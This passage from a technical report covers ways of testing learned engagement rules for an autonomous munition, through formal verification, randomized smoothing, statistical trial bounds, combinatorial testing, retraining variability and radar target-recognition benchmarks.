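The written properties cover whole regions of inputs, so they are more useful to a legal reviewer than robustness around a few test cases. For example, the invented rule never releases when estimated civilian presence is 0.87 or more, because 4*c* + 1.5*q* is at most 5.5, and 5.5 − 3 × 0.87 − 2.9 is negative. This proof covers every possible vehicle, but it works only because the rule has an input for civilian presence. If a rule takes raw images, nobody can describe a bus as inequalities between pixels, so nobody can use a verifier to prove that the rule never releases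 on one.

### Bounding the outputs

Faster tools calculate bounds. They start with the range of each input, work out a range for every node in the next layer, and continue to the output. If the lowest possible score is still above the threshold, the output cannot change.

Suppose *x* is a change in viewing angle, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a tiny network releases if 1.5 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) is at least zero. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which is too low to prove that the network always releases. The true minimum is 0.5, because the two ReLUs can never both be positive. The bound is too pessimistic because it treats them as if they varied independently. Splitting the problem by the sign of *x* fixes this. If *x* ≥ 0, ReLU(−*x*) is zero and the score is at least 0.5, and the same holds for *x* ≤ 0 by symmetry. The best current tools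 combine tighter bounds with splitting and run many cases in parallel on graphics processors.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets, up from 16 sets the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The ACAS Xu properties, some of which originally took days to check, now have a limit of 116 seconds each.

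These totals show roughly how large a network the tools can handle. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. Another 400 questions concern image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the winner must have solved at least 191 of these, because it missed only 209 questions in the whole main track. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but only 18 questions concern it, and the winner could have missed all of them. The totals are therefore good evidence that the tools can handle networks of a few million parameters, but no evidence that they can handle the largest one. The images are also small, at most 64 by 64 pixels for the 400 questions, and for object detection the competition uses a cut-down detector on images of 52 by 52 pixels.

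Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One of the competition's networks labels 84% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% both correct and robust for ε = 2/255. When the same design is trained for ε = 8/255, the figures drop to 57% and 35%. Even for networks trained to be easier to verify, 5% of 60,000 verification questions were still unanswered after 1,000 seconds.

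The competition's newer questions include 50 on whether outputs of the ACAS Xu networks move in the right direction as an input rises. For an engagement rule, the equivalent would be a proof that increasing the number of civilians never changes the decision from hold to release, which Sobol indices cannot establish.

Verification tools can themselves be wrong. The organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. A subtler problem is that many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while processors round. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to a threshold may be valid on one implementation of a network but not on another. A proof about the munition's rule should therefore account for the onboard processor's arithmetic.

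### Decision trees

When a rule's inputs are a short table of numbers, such as *c*, *q* and *r*, engineers may well prefer an ensemble of decision trees to a neural network. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) cites studies in which such ensembles did better on tabular data. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble adds or averages the numbers from all the trees.

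For example, one tree might add 0.6 if *c* is above 0.85 and subtract 0.4 otherwise. A second tree might add 0.3 if *r* is below 0.5 and subtract 0.7 otherwise. The output is release if the total is at least zero. For the vehicle in the example, the total is 0.9. If every input changes by less than 0.05, *c* stays above 0.85 and *r* stays below 0.5, so neither tree's number changes and the rule is locally robust. If *c* falls by 0.05, the total drops to −0.1 and the output becomes hold. The exact margin of 0.05 is easy to find here, although gradients are useless for a rule made of steps.

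Verification gets harder with many trees. The verifier must search for a set of leaves, one from each tree, that a single input within ε can reach and whose total falls on the other side of the threshold. Each added tree multiplies the number of possible sets. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, which depend largely on the dataset and grow exponentially with the size of the model. Random forests, which combine independently trained trees, took about ten times as long as boosted ensembles, in which each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

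*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* points out that if local robustness is required at every possible input, counterexamples are inevitable whenever the decision depends on a continuous input. A rule that releases for some values of a continuous input *c* and holds for others has a threshold somewhere, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. The requirement therefore has to name the inputs at which the rule must be robust, or limit the share of inputs that may lie close to a threshold.

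### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for a model of any size, and the tester only needs to be able to run the model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaces the rule *f* with a smoothed rule *g*. To calculate *g*(*x*), the tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to *x*, runs *f* on the result, repeats this many times and takes the most common output.

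With two outputs, the certified radius has a short derivation. Suppose *f* outputs release with probability *p*, which is more than a half, when the noise is centred on *x*. An adversary then moves the input by δ. The tester knows nothing about *f* except *p*, and so has to assume the worst, which is that *f* outputs hold exactly where the move makes noisy inputs most common. That is the region furthest out in the direction of δ. Along this direction the noise is an ordinary normal variable, so the worst possible *f* outputs release up to a displacement of σΦ⁻¹(*p*) and hold beyond it. (Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.) After the move, the probability of release is:

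Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is more than a half, and release remains the majority output, as long as:

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

The right-hand side is the certified radius, measured as Euclidean distance. For the invented rule with σ = 0.1, the noise changes the score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √27.25, or about 0.52. (The noise can push *c* above 1.) The probability of release is then Φ(0.7/0.52), or about 0.91, and the radius is 0.1 × 1.34 ≈ 0.134. This equals the true decision margin because the invented rule, like the worst possible *f* in the derivation, is a weighted sum with a threshold. For other rules, the true margin of *g* may be larger than the certified radius.

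For a real rule, the tester must estimate *p* from samples and can use only a lower confidence bound. If 910 of 1,000 noisy copies give release, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.88, and the radius falls to about 0.12. With the same share of 100,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.132. The guarantee is statistical because the procedure has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

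Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, when no other certified method had worked on it. They could certify 49% of the test images as correctly labelled and robust at a radius of 0.5, and 12% at a radius of 3. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers brightening the whole image by only a third of one step on the 255-step brightness scale.

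The guarantee applies to the smoothed rule *g*, not to *f*, so the weapon would have to run *g*. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, which is far too slow for a munition that receives many images a second. A prediction without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure then abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An engagement rule could refer such cases to a human, but an adversary could then flood the operator with referrals by pushing inputs towards a tied vote.

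### Smoothing over synthesized radar views

Gaussian noise does not resemble any real disturbance of a radar image. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with changes of viewpoint. The images come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected by a moving aircraft. A vehicle's appearance in these images depends strongly on the viewing angle. A generative model takes one image and produces new views of the same vehicle from randomly chosen directions and elevations. A classifier then labels each view, and the majority label becomes the output.

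The test used MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ground vehicles, with ten vehicle types and a reported 500 images. Without an attack, accuracy was 85% with one generated view, 92% with five and 95% with ten.

| Accuracy | No smoothing | Light Gaussian noise | Ten generated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Strongest gradient-based attack on the pixels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
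| Three false reflections added to the target | 30.5% | 27.6% | 85.6% |

Brignac and colleagues claim that their method improves on Gaussian smoothing both under attack and on clean images. Their table supports this under attack, but Gaussian smoothing with light noise was the most accurate on clean images. At ten times that noise level, accuracy fell to 20%. The test is described as using 500 images, which would make every result a multiple of 0.2%, but most of the smoothed results match 550 images instead. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the gains.

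The method's robustness has been measured in tests, but it has no certified radius. Cohen and colleagues' derivation works because moving the input moves all its noisy copies by the same amount. A small change to a radar image may change the generated views by an unknown amount, so a large majority among the views does not establish a distance within which the output cannot change. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and Brignac and colleagues leave to future work testing against an attacker who knows about the view generator and optimises against the whole system. Many earlier defences without proofs looked good until somebody tried a stronger attack, so the 94% could fall considerably.

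### What a proof covers

A proof of local robustness shows that a rule's output is consistent, but not that it is correct. If the rule misclassifies an image of a bus as a launcher, the proof shows only that it does the same for slightly altered versions of that image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that are both correctly classified and robust, but calculating it requires knowing the correct labels.

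A proof also applies to only one set of parameters, so engineers who retrain the network need a new proof. A proof at 500 test images covers only those images and small changes to them. The next image from the camera will almost certainly fall outside that set, so unless the munition verifies each new image on board, a tester who extends the result to the field is making a statistical argument about similar images.

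Most of the image proofs cover only a classifier's label, but the munition's output can change while the label stays the same. To rule this out, the tester would need to prove a bound on the score or verify the network together with the threshold.

### Rotation, viewpoint, wording and weather

Proofs based on pixel distances are limited because those distances match real disturbances poorly. Turning the camera slightly, for example, changes many pixels by large amounts. Testers can avoid this problem by describing the change directly, in this case as an angle. If that angle alone determines every pixel, they can check whether the output stays the same for all angles between, say, −5 and 5 degrees.

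Proving this is very difficult. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns camera movement indoors. Its creators calculated the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, and the verifier must check every image within these limits, including many that the movement could never produce. The movements are therefore tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 0.01 millimetres in a third of a millionth of a second. A proof over such a small range has no practical use for a weapon, but it shows that tools can handle the geometry.

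Other benchmarks put an image generator in front of the network being tested, so that the inputs are a few settings of the generator. This lets the verifier cover much larger and more realistic changes, but only those that the generator can produce. One benchmark uses a generator that shears images of handwritten digits. Another, for steering a taxiing aircraft, has four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe includes fog, rain or snow. Somebody could train a generator to add fog, but if it never produced fog as thick as that over the farmland, the proof would not cover the munition's flight.

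Reworded reports raise the same problem. In the competition's questions about text, software converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a box encloses the numbers for all the rewordings the researchers generated. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label. A soldier may still phrase a report in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof would not cover it.

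## Statistical evidence from repeated trials and from retraining

Fog, snow and oddly phrased reports are hard to cover with a proof, but testers can run the rule on examples of them and count the failures. A trial might be one flight of the munition over the farmland or one recorded scene fed to its software. Somebody has to define a failure before the trials start, for example as a release on anything other than a launcher.

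### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that the rule fails in a share *p* of cases and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below *p* with 95% confidence, a tester needs so many trials that a rule with that failure rate would rarely get through all of them:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

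For *p* = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. For *p* = 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate is 1% or more, at most 5% of such tests will end without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular rule fails in less than 1% of cases, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

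The test can reject a rule that meets the requirement. A rule that fails in 0.5% of cases is within the 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials. The tester has to choose the plan in advance, because adding trials after a failure gives a bad rule extra chances to pass. If engineers repair the rule after a failure, the count starts again with the repaired version. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe this practice for nuclear reactor protection systems in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*.

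The failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Suppose 2,995 clean trials, each with a single vehicle, support a failure rate below 0.1% per vehicle. If the munition evaluates 50 vehicles on every flight, a rate of 0.1% per vehicle means a failure rate of almost 5% per flight (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

### Trials that resemble each other

Fifty images of the same truck on the same afternoon are not fifty independent trials. If ruts in the mud cause the rule to take the truck for a launcher in one image, they will probably do so in the next. A standard correction from survey statistics is:

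effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of trials in each group of similar scenes, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two trials in the same group. With 1,000 trials in groups of 50 and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the effective number of trials is 1,000 / 10.8, or about 93. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to about 3.2%. If the correlation were 1, each group would count as a single trial, and the bound would be almost 14%.

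The correction is approximate because the correlation alone does not determine the probability of a run with no failures. If failure rates vary between groups according to a beta distribution (a common choice for varying proportions) with the same correlation of 0.2, the bound is about 1.4%, still more than four times the figure for independent trials.

Testers can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because they need to see failures to tell whether they cluster. They have to assume a value or take it from earlier tests. It's safer to collect more varied scenes. With the same correlation, 1,000 trials in 200 groups of five count as about 556 independent trials, and the bound is 0.54%.

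### The mix of conditions

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of software that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of about 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure about 86%. Both measurements are correct for their samples, but a German customer needs the accuracy for the ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, which is 90.7%.

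The differences can be much larger for software that reads reports. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) uses civilian data to argue that reliability in this sense depends on the user's tasks. The language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Its expected score is about 87% for a user whose tasks are 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

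If testers record the conditions of each trial, they can reweight the results for a new mix of conditions, but only for conditions they sampled. Suppose the munition completes 1,000 independent flights without failure, all over dry ground, and a tenth of its real flights will be over snow. The trials don't rule out that it fails every time over snow, so the upper bound on the failure rate for all flights is 0.9 × 0.3% + 10%, or about 10.3%. There may be good reasons to think snow is harmless, but they have to come from outside the trials.

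Wars also change the mix of conditions a system faces after testing has ended. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that accuracy can fall as a conflict alters the surroundings or as armies change their uniforms. They offer no measurements, but fielded systems have had accidents outside tested conditions.

### Covering combinations of conditions

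A random sample of flights may contain no winter night with a camouflaged launcher, simply because such nights are rare. Combinatorial testing chooses scenes deliberately. The tester lists the conditions and their possible values, then picks a small set of scenes in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Four scenes are enough for three conditions with two values each:

| Scene | Season | Light | Launcher |
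|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summer | Day | Uncovered |
| 2 | Summer | Night | Under netting |
| 3 | Winter | Day | Under netting |
| 4 | Winter | Night | Uncovered |

The test scenes include every pair of values, such as winter with night or night with netting. Covering pairs instead of full combinations saves many more scenes as the number of conditions grows. Ten conditions with three values each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and about 15 well-chosen scenes can cover all the pairs.

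The four scenes would miss a rule that fails only on a winter night with netting, because no scene has all three. Testing all triples would require all eight combinations. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most software failures involved one or two conditions. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, nearly all of the failures in thousands of reports involved six or fewer. NIST reasons that if no failure needs more than *t* conditions, testing all combinations of *t* values is in some sense equivalent to testing everything.

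This argument is weaker for learned rules because the NIST reports concern conventional software, in which a programmer might have mishandled the case "altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2". A classifier that takes a million pixels as input may fail because of a texture that no one listed as a test condition. According to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), tests can miss faults that depend on unlisted conditions. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers must also divide continuous conditions into bins. If "low sun" means 0 to 20 degrees above the horizon, one scene at 15 degrees counts as covering that bin, even though glare at 3 degrees remains untested.

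One success in each scene is also poor evidence about a rule that fails only some of the time. To support a failure rate below 1% for every pair in the table, a tester could run each of the four scenes 299 times with fresh vehicles and backgrounds, or 1,196 trials in all. Even then, the total failure rate would reflect conditions in which half of all flights take place at night. Wiesbrock therefore objects to using combinatorial test sets, which are good for finding failures, to estimate accuracy. Estimating how often failures will happen requires a representative sample.

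Coverage can also be measured for training data. In *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, which the Pentagon partly funded, Lanus and Freeman (2025) discuss classifiers that detect aircraft in overhead images of California. According to slides from a workshop at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the southern set had 21,151 images and the northern set 10,849. A classifier trained on the larger southern set did worse on northern images, while one trained on the smaller northern set did equally well on both. Lanus and Freeman suggest that coverage explains this, because the northern images contained more of the south's pairs of conditions than the southern images did of the north's. The explanation is plausible, but two transfers between two regions are weak evidence for it.

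Lanus and Freeman's measure records only whether a pair is present. A training set with one image of a launcher in snow scores the same as a set with a thousand, although a classifier is unlikely to learn as much from one. They acknowledge this and mention early work on measures that count how often each pair appears.

### Failures too rare to observe

Showing that a system fails no more than once in a million flights takes about three million trials without a failure. According to a figure cited in *Certified Control* (2021), civilian self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill less often than human drivers, who cause roughly one death per 100 million miles.

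Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that aviation demands. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running ten copies continuously should expect to wait more than 114,000 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

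Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around this. The first uses the record of past repairs. The failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and a statistical model can extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. The model predicted that the program would be good enough once programmers had fixed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running time.

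The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But proving independence means measuring how often versions fail together, which is as hard as the original problem. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. The failures of three copies of a learned rule trained on the same images would probably overlap at least as much, since all three could learn to respond to ruts.

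The argument depends on how fast testers can run the trials. Butler and Finelli concede that testers could demonstrate very low failure rates in a feasible time if the system receives few inputs in service and can be run much faster than real time. At a thousand images per second, the munition's software could process three million recorded scenes of one image each in 50 minutes. It is harder to get three million independent scenes from the right conditions and establish what was in each. Testers can generate scenes in a simulator, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

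### Combining trials with other evidence

Butler and Finelli argue that testing alone cannot establish extremely low failure rates. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concludes that science can justify only relatively modest reliability claims. Testers can still support a stronger claim by combining trials with analysis, prior evidence or limits on use.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines mathematical analysis of a program with random sampling from the inputs that the analysis cannot settle. Suppose verifiers prove that an engagement rule cannot fail on inputs that make up 90% of the cases it will receive. To show an overall failure rate below 0.1%, testers then only need to show a rate below 1% in the remaining tenth. That takes 299 clean trials from this tenth, compared with 2,995 if they sample from all cases. However, the 90% is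 an estimate, and if it is too high, the claimed reliability will also be too high.

Prior evidence can come from engineering analysis or from similar systems. Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which updates an assessor's beliefs but assumes the worst wherever those beliefs are vague. Suppose that before any trials the assessor has a confidence of θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a target set by the engineers. The requirement is the weaker bound *b*. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the target was met, and just over *b* if it was not. After *n* independent trials without a failure:

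confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

In one of their examples, θ is 75%, ε is one in 100,000 and *b* is one in 10,000. By this formula, 95% confidence takes about 20,500 trials, while the zero-failure bound requires almost 30,000. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence, the number falls to about 8,300. The number of trials therefore depends heavily on the prior belief, and an assessor whose confidence rests only on trust in the manufacturer could pass a weapon after too little testing.

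Doubts about whether trials are independent can reverse this result. When Salako and Zhao allow for some chance that successes and failures cluster, failure-free trials at first raise the assessor's confidence, but after enough of them, confidence starts to fall. A very long run without failures becomes suspicious because the cases may have been too easy, or the people checking the outputs may have missed failures. In some of their scenarios, a few isolated failures leave the assessor more confident than no failures would.

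Their calculation for nuclear reactors partly avoids this problem, because a simple protection program may have no faults. If the assessor is 70% confident of that and 10% confident that results cluster, the assessor's confidence approaches 87.5% but never exceeds it, however many trials pass without failure. Salako and Zhao do not think that the machine learning in self-driving cars can be free of faults, and a learned engagement rule is unlikely to be free of them either.

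Commanders can also limit where the weapon operates. If a bus crosses an area of farmland on one flight in a thousand and the rule releases the munition on 1% of buses, it will strike a bus on about one flight in 100,000. This low rate depends largely on the choice of area, and it would rise if refugees started using the road there. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment of self-driving cars, in which early limits contain the risk while safe driving builds up evidence for wider use.

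Evidence from one stage counts for less in the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, a thousand winter scenarios without failure replace only about 120 summer ones. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a very large amount of failure-free evidence from the old conditions can even make the claim about the new ones harder to support, because it strengthens any existing suspicion that the old conditions were easier.

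### Training the same rule again

A series of trials, like a proof, covers only one set of parameters. Lanus and Freeman note that the outputs of ordinary software vary because somebody changed the code. New training data or a different random seed can change a learned rule's outputs even when the code stays the same.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's *Stability and Generalization* (2002) gives a mathematical definition of stability for training algorithms. Let *f* be the rule trained on all examples, *f*₋ᵢ the rule trained without example *i*, and *ℓ*(*f*, *z*) the loss, which is the size of the rule's error on case *z*. The algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set, every example *i* and every case *z*:

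|*ℓ*(*f*, *z*) − *ℓ*(*f*₋ᵢ, *z*)| ≤ β

A small β means no single training example has much influence. Bousquet and Elisseeff use this to bound how much worse a rule can do on new cases than on its training data. β also limits how much a score can change when the rule is retrained with some examples removed. Suppose the loss is the distance between the munition's score and the correct score of 0 or 1, and β is 0.0001. Removing 500 images could then change a score by up to about 0.05. A launcher that scored 0.96 might now score 0.91, which would change the output from release to referral.

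The definition treats the training algorithm as deterministic, so it does not cover a change of random seed. Useful values of β are also hard to prove for large neural networks. In practice, testers have to train several copies and compare their outputs.

As with the classifier in clear air and in fog, equal accuracy tells them little about how often two copies will agree. Rules that can only release or hold have only one way to be wrong, so two of them agree wherever both are wrong. Therefore:

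disagreement = error rate of the first + error rate of the second − 2 × share of cases where both are wrong

Two rules that are each 95% accurate can disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make the same errors, to 10%, if they share none. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 9.5%.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of similarly accurate models with conflicting outputs, and measures it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competing model disagrees with the chosen one. Discrepancy is the largest share of outputs that would change if a single competing model replaced it. Suppose one retrained copy of the munition's rule disagrees with the original on four vehicles out of 100, and another copy disagrees on six different vehicles. If these are the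 only competitors, ambiguity is 10% and discrepancy is 6%. Discrepancy is more useful to a commander who wants to know how much an update could change, but ambiguity is more relevant to the crew of a particular truck, because it counts every vehicle whose treatment depends on which copy the engineers install.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) examines the same problem case by case, using civilian data on criminal defendants and German credit applicants. Many copies of a model, each trained on a resampled version of the data, classify the same person. Self-consistency is the probability that two of these copies agree. For example, if 80 of 100 copies of an engagement rule release on a vehicle and 20 hold, two randomly chosen copies have about a 68% chance of agreeing. Cooper also describes a group of models that abstains when its members agree too little, much as a smoothed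 rule abstains when its vote is too close.

Retraining can also show which conditions affect a model's performance. Lanus and Freeman describe experiments in which researchers left one combination of conditions out of the training data, trained a new model from scratch and compared its results on cases with and without that combination. When the task was to detect aircraft in satellite images, resolution, hour of day and type of landscape affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft found. Season affected only the share found, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. An engineer who updates a similar classifier with images from a new landscape should therefore expect its outputs to change.

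### Regression tests after an update

A regression test checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Testers keep a fixed set of cases, run the old and new versions on all of them and compare the outputs for each case. They can calculate the share of changed outputs without labels, but they must know the correct outputs to tell improvements from new errors. They should count new wrong releases separately from new wrong holds.

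In this invented example, both versions evaluate the same 1,000 vehicles:

| | Old version | Errors fixed | New errors | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong releases | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Wrong holds | 40 | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| All errors | 50 | 25 | 15 | 40 |

The update raised accuracy from 95% to 96%, but it also doubled wrong releases, and 12 vehicles that the old version would have spared are now targets. The outputs changed for 40 vehicles, or 4%, although accuracy changed by only one percentage point. If the rule can also refer cases to a human, testers need to count changes to and from referral too, because an update that refers many more cases may overload the operator.

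The 4% is easier to interpret if the testers know how much retraining alone changes the outputs. They can measure this by retraining the old version on its old data with several random seeds. If these copies also differ from the original on about 4% of cases, the new data may have caused few of the changes.

A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful each time engineers use it to adjust the rule, because they fit the rule to those 1,000 vehicles. Testers therefore need some fresh cases for every update. If the fresh cases are a representative sample, the zero-failure bound applies to them too, so 299 independent cases without a new wrong release show with 95% confidence that the rate of new wrong releases is below 1%.

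An update also reduces the value of the earlier trials, whether or not it requires a new legal review. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list retraining among the changes that make old evidence uncertain, but their calculation assumes that only the system's surroundings change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* does consider new versions of a system, and shows that clean trials of the old version count fully for the new one only if the assessor is certain that the new one is no worse. The update in the table doubled the number of wrong releases, so its engineers could not claim that the new version is even likely to be no worse.

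## Laboratory experiments on target recognition

Researchers can find out which conditions make a rule fail by changing one condition at a time and comparing the results. Much of the public work of this kind tests automatic target recognition, often on radar images. Target recognition supplies the labels and scores that an engagement rule acts on.

### Radar images and public datasets

A synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses as an aircraft or satellite carries it, and a computer combines the echoes from many positions into one image. This image is much sharper than the radar's small antenna could produce from a single position. The radar works at night and through cloud and smoke. Each pixel's brightness depends on how much energy comes back from one patch of ground, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, often beside a dark shadow. The brightest points tend to come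 from surfaces and corners that reflect the pulses straight back.

If the aircraft moves a few degrees around the vehicle, a metal plate that was reflecting pulses back to the radar may reflect them elsewhere, and another part of the vehicle may become the brightest. The same can happen if the radar points down more steeply (a larger depression angle). *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) explains that such changes in viewing angle make images of the same target differ more from each other and make different targets harder to tell apart.

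Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of the studies in this field still use MSTAR, the 1990s dataset on which Brignac and colleagues tested their smoothing method. It has 14,557 images of ten types of military vehicle. In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Modern networks classify about 99% of the test images correctly.

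This figure overstates performance in the field for several reasons. The two angles are almost the same, and most of the public images come from one grassy site. Each image is a small crop with a vehicle in the middle, so the classifier doesn't have to find the vehicle. Every test image also shows one of the ten vehicles, so the classifier never has to recognise that an object is something else, such as a school bus.

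High scores on MSTAR do not carry over to other datasets either. In *FSCE* (2026), one network scored 99.4% on MSTAR but 86.4% on FUSAR-Ship and 50.5% on OpenSARShip, two sets of ship images. The ship images come from satellites and are much less detailed than MSTAR's, so the lower scores could reflect the change of target, the change in image quality, or both.

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR as a harder replacement for MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, at four depression angles. They give its size as 194,324 images, but Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, points out that this counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems. The version he used has 97,375 images. The dataset's standard test divides the images at random, which can put nearly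 identical views of a vehicle in both the training set and the test set, so scores on that test may be too high.

### Changes of angle, scene and sensor

Liu and colleagues tested ten models on ATRNet-STAR, changing one condition between training and testing. One model, SARATR-X, had learned from about 180,000 radar images before this training. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Condition changed | Best of ten models | SARATR-X |
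|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Polarization of the radar waves | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 30° | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Depression angle, from 15° to 60° | 21.3% | 20.5% |
| Direction of view, from a 60° sector to all others | 29.0% | 26.4% |
| Scene, from open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 19.5% |

Smaller training sets could explain part of the decline, but they can't explain most of the drop to 19.5%. The tests with a changed condition used between 18,636 and 27,711 training images, compared with 68,091 in the first row. But in another test, where training and test conditions were similar, SARATR-X got 85.2% right across 50 vehicle types with only 18,071 training images.

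In woodland, where trees add their own echoes, seven of the ten models scored below 7%. In other scenes, buildings and roadside trees also hid parts of vehicles. Real obstructions make the test more realistic than simulated noise or blocked-out pixels would, but researchers cannot separate the effect of hidden parts from the effect of an unfamiliar background.

The scene matters outside radar too, as in Lanus and Freeman's example of aircraft detection in overhead images of California.

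Shaya examined depression angle more closely, using the ConvNeXt-Small network and 230 training images per vehicle type in every test. When the nearest training angle was 15° away, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at a gap of 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. For vehicles seen at 45°, training only at 30° gave 71% accuracy, while dividing the images between 15° and 30° gave 64%. Adding angles might help if the number of images also increased, but Shaya did not test this.

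Armies are likely to have images of some vehicles at every angle and of others at only a few. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types at both 15° and 60°, and of ten other types at 15° only. At 60°, the network recognised 69% of the images of the 30 types but only 9% of the images of the ten, and it labelled 89.5% of the images of the ten as one of the 30. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60°, accuracy at that angle was 22%, so adding 60° images for most types made the network worse at recognising the rest.

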